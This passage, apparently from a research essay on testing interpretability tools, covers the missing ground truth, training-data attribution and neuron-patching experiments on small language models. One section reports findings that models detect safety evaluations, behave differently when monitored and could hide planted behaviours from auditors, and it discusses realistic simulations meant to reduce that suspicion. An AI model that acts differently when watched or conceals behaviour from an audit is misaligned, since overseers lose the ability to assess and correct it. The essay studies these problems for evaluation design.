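In a paired recording, a second electrode independently records when a neuron fires, but no instrument provides a similar check on a mechanism in an ordinary language model. Sharkey and colleagues point out that developers almost never understand these mechanisms, so they can't supply the answer either. The circuits that people have worked out by hand aren't reliable enough to serve as ground truth.

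Fully documented training could help with part of this, but it wouldn't show how a model does what it learned. Because Pythia's training data is public, Makou and colleagues could count how often each token appeared in it. But the counts didn't show whether the models handled rare and common tokens differently, so the researchers had to run experiments on the models to find out.

Documentation is more useful for questions about where a behaviour came from. Researchers could remove a set of documents, repeat the training and see whether the behaviour still appears. They could then check a tool that claims to trace behaviours to training data against a real answer, without any artificial planting, although the result would not confirm that a proposed circuit is correct. Repeating a full training run is expensive. Repeating one stage costs less, and the experimenters did this with OLMo to make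 their most realistic quirks.

### Models can recognise a test

Unlike an RNA molecule, a language model can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests and adjust* (June 2026) reported a finding by Neo Research that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), said that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored.

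This could distort an auditing game in either direction. A model that suspects an audit might hide its planted behaviour, which would make tools that depend on conversation look worse than they are. Or models with planted behaviour might be more suspicious of an audit than clean models are, and a tool could then tell them apart by detecting suspicion instead of the behaviour.

The problem doesn't affect every test. A tool that reads only a model's weights avoids it, because the weights are the same whether or not the model recognizes that it is being tested. Small networks such as those in INTERPBENCH also avoid it, because they cannot represent the idea of a test.

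More realistic tests help keep large models from suspecting that they are being tested. UK AISI used the Petri system to build a simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri itself. The institute also put real tasks from its own staff into the simulation to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings.

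However, a model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its output. Researchers could look for signs of this suspicion in its activations. Anthropic already uses interpretability in a similar way, and *Claude Fable 5* describes analyses indicating that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its actions are transgressive. But using one interpretability tool to check whether a test of another was fair brings back part of the original problem, because the first tool also needs to be tested.

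### What networks make easier

In some ways, neural networks are much better test objects than anything in biology. Experimenters can give every auditor an identical copy of a model. They can also read every activation, change any of them, and rerun the same input, whereas a neuroscientist can't replay a moment in an animal's brain with one neuron switched off.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how thorough such experiments can be. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step (Simba in this example). This made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

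Yavuz tested all 4,096 possible subsets of twelve neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it, which is more evidence that such explanations aren't unique.

Easy access also allows stricter controls. When Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero on questions about capital cities, a model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because these neurons had nearly the same values every time. The model depended on them, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular city.

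Measurements of a network can be noisy because computers round numbers, and the result can depend on how many inputs they process together. In the two-step experiments, repeating a measurement with a different batch size and without stored intermediate results shifted the gap between the two answers' scores by as much as 0.125 to 0.5, depending on the model. Yavuz had included questions with gaps as small as 1, so an error of that size could matter. Using more precise numbers reduces the problem but takes more memory.
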